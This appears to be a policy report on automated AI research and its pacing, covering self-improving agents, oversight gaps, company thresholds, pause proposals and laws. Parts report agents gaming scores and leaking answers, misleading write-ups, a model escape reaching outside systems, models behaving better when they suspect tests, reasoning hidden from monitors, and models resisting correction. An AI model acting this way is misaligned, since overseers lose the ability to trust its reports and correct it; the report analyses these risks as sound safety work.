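The evidence for compounding in the models above comes from past trends. A more direct test is to let an AI system improve itself and see whether the new version is better at the job. Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, published such an experiment in July 2026. In its system, AIDE², one agent repeatedly rewrites a second agent, whose job is to improve machine learning programs. The first agent took about 100 steps over eight days, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026).

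By the end, the second agent did better than a version that experts had tuned by hand for two years, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). The first agent judged the second by a score that the second couldn't see, so tricks that raised only the visible score didn't help it get selected. The second agent's rate of cheating fell from 63% to 34%, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026).

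Taking eight days rather than two years doesn't mean that the system worked 90 times as fast as the experts, who presumably had other things to do and had to invent the agent that AIDE² started from. The changes were also to the software around a language model, not to the model itself. Testing a new set of instructions can take minutes, whereas producing a new frontier model takes months and a great many processors.

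Beating the experts shows that an agent can improve a research agent. Showing that the gains compound would require the improved agent to take over the rewriting and progress faster than the original did, and its successor to be faster still. AI Agent Store calls Weco's claim only "Level-1" recursive self-improvement.

There is better evidence that stronger models help people more. Kwa reports that code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff were using Mythos Preview, and 8 times in the second. By Kwa's simplest formula, uplift in those quarters was 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. Some of this increase surely came from people learning to use agents, and the last rise was smaller than the one before, but better models seem to have sped up building their successors.

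Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a similar extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that time.

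These extrapolations start from a single doubling of the pace, which could have two causes. Coding agents may have given research a large one-time boost that will level off as the remaining work becomes the bottleneck, or the doubling may be the start of a process in which each gain speeds up later research. The two would look much the same so far. After a one-time boost, Anthropic's pace should settle at around twice the old rate, while compounding gains should push it to three or four times that rate even without faster growth in computing.

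## Safety concerns about speeding up capabilities

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach while it works, but the company wants to use the results outside it. If an agent finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth less computing, its company will use the method in the next big training run and get a stronger model for the same money, even if the agent never touched anything outside its sandbox. Sandboxes guard against accidents and escapes, like the one at OpenAI in July 2026. They slow the growth of capabilities (what models can do) only when they hinder researchers, which companies try to prevent.

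Even a perfect sandbox would therefore leave people with reasons to worry about how fast models improve and how well anyone understands the process.

### How researchers see the risk

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. Field, Douglas and Krueger had invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

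The 80% figure may not represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or taken part in related workshops, and found the other ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who take the idea seriously were probably also more willing to spend an hour discussing it.

Eighteen interviewees said that automated research would make other AI risks worse. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen feared that people and institutions would adapt too slowly. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive progress at some point in the interview. Since 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked the risk of automated research among the most serious, at least 11 must have both done so and doubted that progress would explode.

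Researchers at frontier companies mostly expected steady improvement in AI to be enough to automate their work, while academics more often expected an obstacle that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Many in both groups thought that coming up with good ideas, or recognising them, would be harder for AI than carrying them out.

Interviewees explained this split in several ways. People at the companies had repeatedly seen models do things that sceptics had ruled out. But companies also have investors to impress, and they attract staff who already believe in the technology. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one participant said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

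The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Evidence since then, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, supports the company researchers' view on speed. It is much weaker evidence on whether agents can come up with the ideas.

CSET held its workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They disagreed widely about how likely runaway progress is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparations should start now. They also described several ways in which automation could unfold:

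- AI automates more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next.
- AI automates more and more of the research, but further improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- Some tasks stay beyond AI, and these hold research to a pace that people can manage.
- Automation keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may go very fast with people still at the centre of it.

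Fast research and a loss of human control usually appear together in discussions of automated AI research, but a company could have either without the other.

### Less time to test and respond

Faster AI research could leave less time to test frontier models and pass laws. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, warned that faster research could bring forward skills useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also warned that faster research "could outpace the ability to measure capabilities", assess the risks and test safeguards. AISI added that progress could also slow down.

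A formula from Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, helps to show the size of the problem. Effective computing is the amount of physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If physical computing doubles every $\tau_C$ months and efficiency doubles every $\tau_A$ months, effective computing doubles every $\tau_E$ months, where

$$\frac{1}{\tau_E} = \frac{1}{\tau_C} + \frac{1}{\tau_A}$$

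Lermen uses published estimates that computing doubles every 7 months and efficiency every 8, which together double effective computing every 3.7 months. If agents cut the doubling time for efficiency from 8 months to 4, effective computing would double every 2.5 months. It would grow 2.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold in the three months that a thorough round of tests might take, and 26-fold instead of 9-fold over a year. The 8-month estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

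Testing can lag behind the use of new models. At OpenAI, for example, researchers were already running experiments on Astra-class models when the company found the first signs of critical cyber capabilities.

Institutions outside the companies move even more slowly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain, and that governments could rush to pass rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. They also think rapid progress could finally get policymakers' attention.

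Chan and colleagues argue that the order in which capabilities arrive matters as well as the speed. If AI becomes good at predicting attacks before it becomes good at helping people build weapons, faster research could make everyone safer. Some skills help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds security flaws helps defenders if they can repair their systems before attackers use the same flaws, and faster research could shorten the time they have to make repairs.

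A company that speeds up its research can still wait for the tests to finish before it trains or releases the next model, but it loses ground if its competitors don't wait too. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, but only after the July escape.

There may also be a delay between automating AI research and large effects elsewhere. Some participants in CSET's workshop thought that a model able to do AI research would quickly become good at most other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field, or slow trial and error with physical experiments. If the second group is right, governments would have some time to respond after AI research became highly automated. The delay would probably be shortest for hacking, which uses many of the same programming skills as AI research.

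### Models that outsiders can't see

A company that uses its strongest model only internally knows things about AI that nobody else does. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, four expected a public release, and six expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version.

The interviewees who expected secrecy mostly gave commercial reasons much like Gwern's. Keeping an advantage over competitors comes up in twelve transcripts, and the shortage of processors in ten. One former employee of a frontier company estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. The need for money, which is a reason against secrecy, comes up in ten transcripts. A startup founder thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy, and so far that view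 has been closer to the truth.

CSET's report warns that research inside a company could speed up enormously with few visible signs, until the resulting systems start operating outside the company and suddenly have large effects. It says outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes the redactions to a concern that the details might help other companies develop similar techniques. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, has the same reservations about the redactions and the share sale, but thinks a crude form of self-improvement is already happening.

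A company might hide an acceleration from its competitors or exaggerate one to investors, and secrecy makes it hard for the public to tell which.

Keeping a model internal has safety benefits, because it prevents outsiders from misusing the model and gives the company time to study it. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and improvements before it released GPT-4. But an internal model can still endanger outsiders, as when the models that escaped in July reached other organisations' systems. Companies can also release information without releasing the model. OpenAI has begun to publish measurements of how much its agents contribute to research, and says the law should require every company to do so.

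### More work than people can read

Lermen estimated how much text a large population of research agents would produce. The estimate assumes 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens per second around the clock:

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \approx 860 \text{ billion tokens per day}$$

To read it, Lermen imagines 1,000 full-time researchers who do nothing else. At 250 words per minute for 40 hours a week, they would get through

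$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 250 \times 60 \times 40}{7} \approx 86 \text{ million words per day}$$

If a token is roughly a word, they could read one word in 10,000. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing, which doubles every seven months, the share they could read would fall to about one in a million after four years.

The assumptions are optimistic about how much work the agents can do. The figure of 1,000 tokens per second comes from a report of one model's speed on some of Nvidia's fastest chips. Real agents often wait for experiments, and Lermen assumes that other agents will use the processors in the meantime.

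Even a smaller estimate implies that researchers could not read most of what their agents write. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If they wrote only 50 tokens per second, they would produce about 8 million tokens per researcher each day. A researcher who read for eight hours would get through 120,000 words, or about one word in 68.

But nobody has to read everything an agent writes. Much of it is reasoning about ideas that the agent soon drops, and a manager doesn't need to know every thought an employee had. Chan and colleagues compare agents to high-level programming languages, which let people write complicated software without writing machine instructions themselves. The comparison works for code with good tests but less well for research, because the compiler that produces those instructions follows fixed rules and, unlike an agent,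 has no score to game.

People can instead read a random sample, but this misses rare problems. If reviewers read one output in 10,000, they have about a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it occurs 30,000 times. A fault that occurs once has a 0.01% chance of being in the sample, and a single harmful act might cause a disaster.

To catch rare problems, a company needs other models to read all the output and report what looks suspicious. Google DeepMind has proposed using monitors that use little compute and pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. Chan and colleagues point out that agents are in some ways easier to supervise than people. Agents leave detailed records, and a company can watch them constantly, which employees would not accept.

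Lermen doubts that this will be enough. People who supervise a system that usually works stop checking it carefully, much as Claude Code's users did with its permission requests. False alarms make this worse. Many monitors also rely on the agent's written reasoning, and researchers have found ways for models to reason without putting the steps into words. An agent assigned to make models more efficient might adopt one of these methods because it raises the score, and so unintentionally make its successor harder to monitor.

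Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can narrow the gap, but only if researchers spend the time it saves checking results. It can widen the gap if the company employs fewer researchers, or if those who remain no longer know the code well enough to notice a mistake. Some Anthropic employees already describe something like this loss of knowledge.

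### Flaws that pass to the next model

Agents now write training data, grade answers and edit the code that trains their successors, so a flaw in one model can carry over to the next. AISI notes that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models shapes the next one more. One employee of a frontier company told CSET's workshop about using AI to make around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks. Nobody could check a thousand of these as carefully as a few handmade ones, and a grading mistake repeated across many of them would teach the next model the wrong thing.

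Lin and colleagues saw a small version of this. Their student model learned to repeat GPT-6 Sol's mistake about nanochat's optimiser, and kept repeating it until they added results from real experiments.

Real experiments could correct that mistake because a training run shows whether a change works. It's much harder to tell whether a model is honest, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but tools that read its internal activity found signs that it suspected one in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that ordinary tests made the model look a little better than it was, though it doesn't show that the model had hidden aims.

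Careful testing can control the flaws it finds while others accumulate. If each generation adds ten flaws and testing then removes half of all the flaws present, the number left after testing never exceeds ten. But if the tests can't detect a certain kind of flaw, and each generation adds ten of that kind, there will be 50 after five generations.

Several people at CSET's workshop raised a more speculative danger, in which a capable model has aims its developers don't want and uses its research work to pursue them. The aims could arise by accident during training, or somebody could plant them. Lermen fears that a sufficiently powerful successor could then resist correction, so that developers could no longer retrain it or return to an older model, as they usually would.

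People also introduce bugs and bad data, and Chan and colleagues think better models might make fewer mistakes than people. That would reduce accidental flaws, but it wouldn't help against a model that deliberately passed on its aims, because a more capable model would also be better at hiding them.

### Power and racing

Frontier research currently depends on a few thousand people. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, since a company can copy its AI researchers and run the copies in parallel. Anyone with the model and enough processors to run it would have these extra workers.

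Faster progress also makes a given lead more valuable. At the current rates Lermen gives, a company six months ahead of a rival has about 3 times the rival's effective computing. If agents halve the time it takes to double efficiency at both companies, the same six-month lead gives it about 5 times the rival's effective computing. If only the leader has such agents, its lead also lengthens. Six of the 25 interviewees worried about power concentrating in this way, and one feared that the first to automate AI research would control AI's future permanently.

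Power could also become more concentrated inside a company. Chan and colleagues worry that a handful of people could end up deciding whether to develop dangerous capabilities. If a company relied on agents instead of hundreds of researchers, it would have to persuade fewer people to cooperate, and fewer could object, resign or warn outsiders.

A company would find it hard to keep a lead permanently. Some interviewees expected knowledge to spread through spying, staff changing jobs, or other companies making the same discovery. Competitors can also train their models on the leading model's answers, unless its developer uses it only internally. Knowing a method is also of limited use without the processors to apply it.

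The fear of falling behind is enough to cause a race, whether or not anyone could win it permanently. CSET's report predicts that companies will automate their research as quickly as they can, even if they dislike the consequences, because their competitors are doing the same. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement warning that those companies may be close to automating AI research.

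### The case for going ahead

Slowing AI development also has downsides. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says that a decision to slow AI should not be taken lightly. More advanced AI could speed up economic growth and help find cures for diseases, and a delay would harm people who are ill now.

OpenAI's main safety argument is that the same agents can work on safety: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. If agents can do it well, a company could assign thousands of them to a field that has always been short of people. The agents could also help protect power grids and other important systems from attack.

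Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment only partly supports this argument. Its agents beat the human researchers but also cheated, and the method the researchers tried on a production model barely helped. OpenAI itself says it can't assume that safety will keep pace, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Companies also point out that people remain in charge. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. AISI described the industry similarly in late November. This is an important safeguard because a company can still change direction, but it is weaker if the people in charge have only their agents' reports to go on. When Owen and Bye had agents invent a training method, the agents' write-ups were misleading enough that a manager who trusted them would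 have made a bad decision.

Another argument is that if one company holds back, it only lets another take the lead, perhaps a less careful one. This is plausible, since a company can't make its competitors hold back too. But every company can tell itself that it is the careful one, so they all go faster for this reason, including those that would rather slow down.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published both its progress towards automated research and Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The two publications are consistent if OpenAI thinks that slowing down works only when everyone does it.

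### Whether automation favours capabilities over safety

The value of automated safety research depends on how much faster it goes than capabilities research. Lermen argues that automation will speed up capabilities research much more, because capabilities are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best models rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. An agent can try a change, see whether a score like this improves, and try again. No comparable score measures whether a model is honest or would let people correct it. Experiments alone also can't answer some alignment questions, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it disagree.

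Mistakes are also harder to notice in safety research. Tests will usually show when a new training method doesn't improve a model's programming, but a safety method that teaches the model to behave well only during tests will look like a success. Models can sometimes fake high performance too, although Lermen says they can't. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, agents lowered their loss by leaking the answers, but the researchers found the leak and could fix it with a stricter test. It's much less clear what test would expose a model that behaves well only when there are signs that it's being watched.

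On the other hand, some safety research can be scored. The weak-to-strong problem had a score, which is why the agents could make progress on it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also has benchmarks. In security, researchers can check whether a fix stops a known attack, and they can test a monitor by having a model misbehave deliberately and counting how often the monitor detects it.

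Some of the most important capabilities research is also hard to score. Agents did badly in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, where they had to judge whether their experiments were fair tests of an idea. Automation may therefore speed up the measurable parts of both safety and capabilities research and leave the rest to people. Capabilities research would probably still gain more, because a larger share of it seems to be measurable.

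A company can compensate by changing what its agents work on. Suppose it spends 90% of its research effort on capabilities and 10% on safety, and agents make the first 3 times as fast but the second only 1.5 times as fast. The ratio of capabilities work to safety work doubles, from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. To restore the old ratio, the company has to raise safety's share $s$ until

$$\frac{3(1-s)}{1.5\,s} = 9$$

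which gives $s = 2/11$, or about 18%. That is a large change, but well within a company's power. It restores only the balance between the two fields, and doesn't help with safety problems that agents can't work on at all.

Without data, it is hard to say whether companies need to make such a change. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether productivity gains differed between safety teams and other teams. They suggested that companies survey both and test their models on both kinds of research. Anthropic has polled its research teams about uplift, so asking safety and capabilities staff separately would take little extra work.

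## Limits that companies and governments have set or proposed

Most AI safety rules apply when a company releases a model. The company's researchers may have used the model for months by then, so a rule meant to slow automated research has to cover internal use.

A rule of this kind needs a trigger, a requirement and someone to check compliance. The trigger can be a test result, a measured rise in the pace of research, or the end of a training run. The requirement can range from a written risk assessment to a ban on using the model for research. The company's own staff, outside evaluators or a regulator may do the checking.

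Some triggers require far more judgment than others. Anyone with access to the records can tell whether 14 days have passed since a model finished training. Determining whether AI has doubled the pace of research is much harder. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on that question and still wouldn't be surprised if the multiplier were 1.3 or 3.

Companies can also limit what outside evaluators publish. METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but kept the right to say when information had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers can therefore learn that important evidence is missing, but can't evaluate that evidence themselves.

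A company can obey the wording of a limit while giving up little. Researchers can move to a model that the rule doesn't cover, as they did when OpenAI restricted Astra. The company can call a better model a minor update, or describe capabilities research as safety research. It can also change any rule that it set for itself.

### Company thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for automated AI research. The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

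| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average happen in one |
| OpenAI | AI is worth "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" to every researcher | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
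| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's lower threshold mainly requires better security to prevent theft of the model. At the higher one, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. Google DeepMind also requires stronger security, and in September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach these thresholds. At its lower threshold, Anthropic required security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims.

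A company would meet Anthropic's higher threshold if its research went twice as fast as before, but its research would have to go five times as fast to meet the speed part of OpenAI's.

"Twice as fast" also depends on what the company measures. Anthropic's 2025 policy used effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of $35^2$, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. The estimates that Lermen uses imply growth of about 9-fold a year now, so by this measure progress has not sped up. On the index of test results that METR studied, the pace of progress has roughly doubled.

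Anthropic's current threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while the older one used an average. The fastest rate can't be lower than the average, so the new threshold is at least as hard to reach on the same measure. But Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The clearest case of a threshold changing how a company uses a model internally is OpenAI's restriction of Astra in August, under a threshold for hacking rather than AI research. OpenAI acted on early evidence alone, which is sensible when a test takes weeks and the model is already in use.

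Critics have objected to how Anthropic applied and revised its thresholds. In February 2026, the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Staff know the work best, but they also want to keep using the model. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. It instead promised regular risk reports and said it would delay development if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

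Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful companies carried on. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that he understood the change but worried that without the tripwires, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This problem is especially serious for automated research, where AI takes over a little more of the work each month.

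### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two limits on itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei described the first. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that anyone who stole the model would need. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

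The AI Futures Project expects a six-week delay to an Anthropic training run to make very little difference. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers and agents keep looking for better training methods during the six weeks, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

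If the efficiency of training methods doubles every eight months, it rises by about 13% in six weeks. The run that starts in January therefore gets roughly as much from its processors as a run 13% larger would have got in November. If agents have cut the doubling time to four months, the figure is about 27%. Anthropic's main loss is six weeks of using the new model in products and research.

The delay may still be worthwhile. Its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before the run, and we can't judge from two extra days of progress whether Anthropic managed that. A reader of StanislavKrym's post, who had no inside evidence, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, who also had none, replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a sham pause announced so publicly.

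The second limit is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The company calls this an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents it as a first step towards a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it.

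Amodei wants to draw a line between two kinds of automation. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations, and nobody proposes to ban that. The other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, with no person involved or able to understand what is happening. A waiting period forces a gap between generations, so people can test each new model before it starts changing the next.

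Research continues during the wait because everyone keeps using the previous model. The wait slows researchers more when models are improving faster. If better models double the pace of research every $D$ days, researchers whose tools are always $L$ days old work at $2^{-L/D}$ times the speed they would reach without the wait.

| Time for better models to double the pace | Speed lost to a 14-day wait | Speed lost to a 60-day wait |
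|---|---|---|
| One year | 3% | 11% |
| Three months | 10% | 37% |
| One month | 28% | 75% |

The wait holds back little progress while the pace is steady, but a great deal if the pace becomes explosive. This fits Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that limits the reaction.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its agreement with Lifland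 is not independent support.

These estimates may be too high. In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it applies to every small improvement in a model, which isn't clear from the wording. If the wait applied only to major models, and one came out every 60 days, researchers would still have the newest one for 46 of those days under the 14-day rule. The rule also starts the wait "after training", so read literally, it doesn't cover an unfinished version of the model.

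Amodei argued in an earlier essay that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it delayed development by a year or two. Gould and Bostock point out that his later proposal would add far less time than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude remained before the edge, and all research stopped for 14 days at each one, the total delay would be only 84 days.

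### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the rules shared so that careful companies don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

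The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{total loss} / \text{number of tokens}}$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea about a week earlier and published the company's figures. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, the exponent in the formula, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of almost exactly 2.

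Perplexity has advantages as a limit because it is a single number that can be measured before the later stages of training begin, whether people or agents did the research. Pachocki wants companies to stay above an agreed perplexity until they reach a specific monitoring milestone, such as developing a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 130, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 2.7 and 1.9. The second model then looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens, as autoresearch does, would remove this difference, but everyone would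 also have to use the same text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures for loss and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it misses the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover.

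The last objection matters most. When OpenAI restricted one model, its researchers moved the processors to other models, and a company that reached the perplexity limit would have the same reason to move its processors to reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, companies could obey the limit and still build superhuman AI researchers.

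As an example of gaming, they describe a model that gives the letter Z zero probability. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be nearly as useful as before. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one, and some changes to training would make it unclear what counts as cheating.

Another difficulty is that researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay. A company that later broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit work on new pretraining methods too. They still support the proposal, because a standard with gaps can be improved and even a temporary delay gives people more time.

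OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This criticism is fair for now, because a limit can't stop anyone until it has a number.

### Slowing down together

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. They ask the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the pace of automated AI development. They don't ask for a pause. They argue that society may need the option of slowing development to gain time, that no company or country can risk slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. One signatory warned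 that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. For a joint slowdown, he wants evaluators to work inside every company, and democratic governments and industry to set the pace together. He also wants to coordinate with China while keeping limits on chip exports.

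The evaluators matter because each company would need evidence that its competitors had slowed down. Anthropic has proposed that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. The figures on computing power may be the most useful for checking an agreement, since a company that had cut its capabilities research should be using fewer processors for it. But someone would still have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research.

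The AI Futures Project thinks this is too little. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so he considers an international deal essential. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious, and resume slowly if China refused. It also prefers a direct cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

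One company could also pause conditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other company pauses. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It would lose little if the attempt failed, although a few months could be enough to lose the lead. Irving adds that an agreement to pause only if others do isn't necessarily easier to get, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about the rest.

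Others propose requiring a company to argue in writing that its model won't cause harm or escape control, and to halt if outside auditors aren't convinced. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make this argument convincingly for a dangerous model, so auditors under pressure may approve weak arguments. The proposal also doesn't address methods that a thief could steal before the company deploys any model.

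### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is the most direct law on internal use. Its strictest rules apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of these assessments, normally every three months.

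The law makes a company's own promises partly enforceable, because a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its published framework. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents use $1 million of computing, at customer prices, in about six weeks. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't set any capability limit or require permission to use a model.

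SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. If a model escapes and nobody is hurt, the escape counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

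The position in the European Union is less clear. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful models, and presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. But these duties mostly apply to models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches that market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, say that the duties shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties. A company that trained a model in America and used it only there, for research, would have a good argument that the Act didn't apply.

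Amodei's outline for a federal law would go further than any of these. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block the training or the use. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects disputes over how to use it because the science of risk assessment is immature. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

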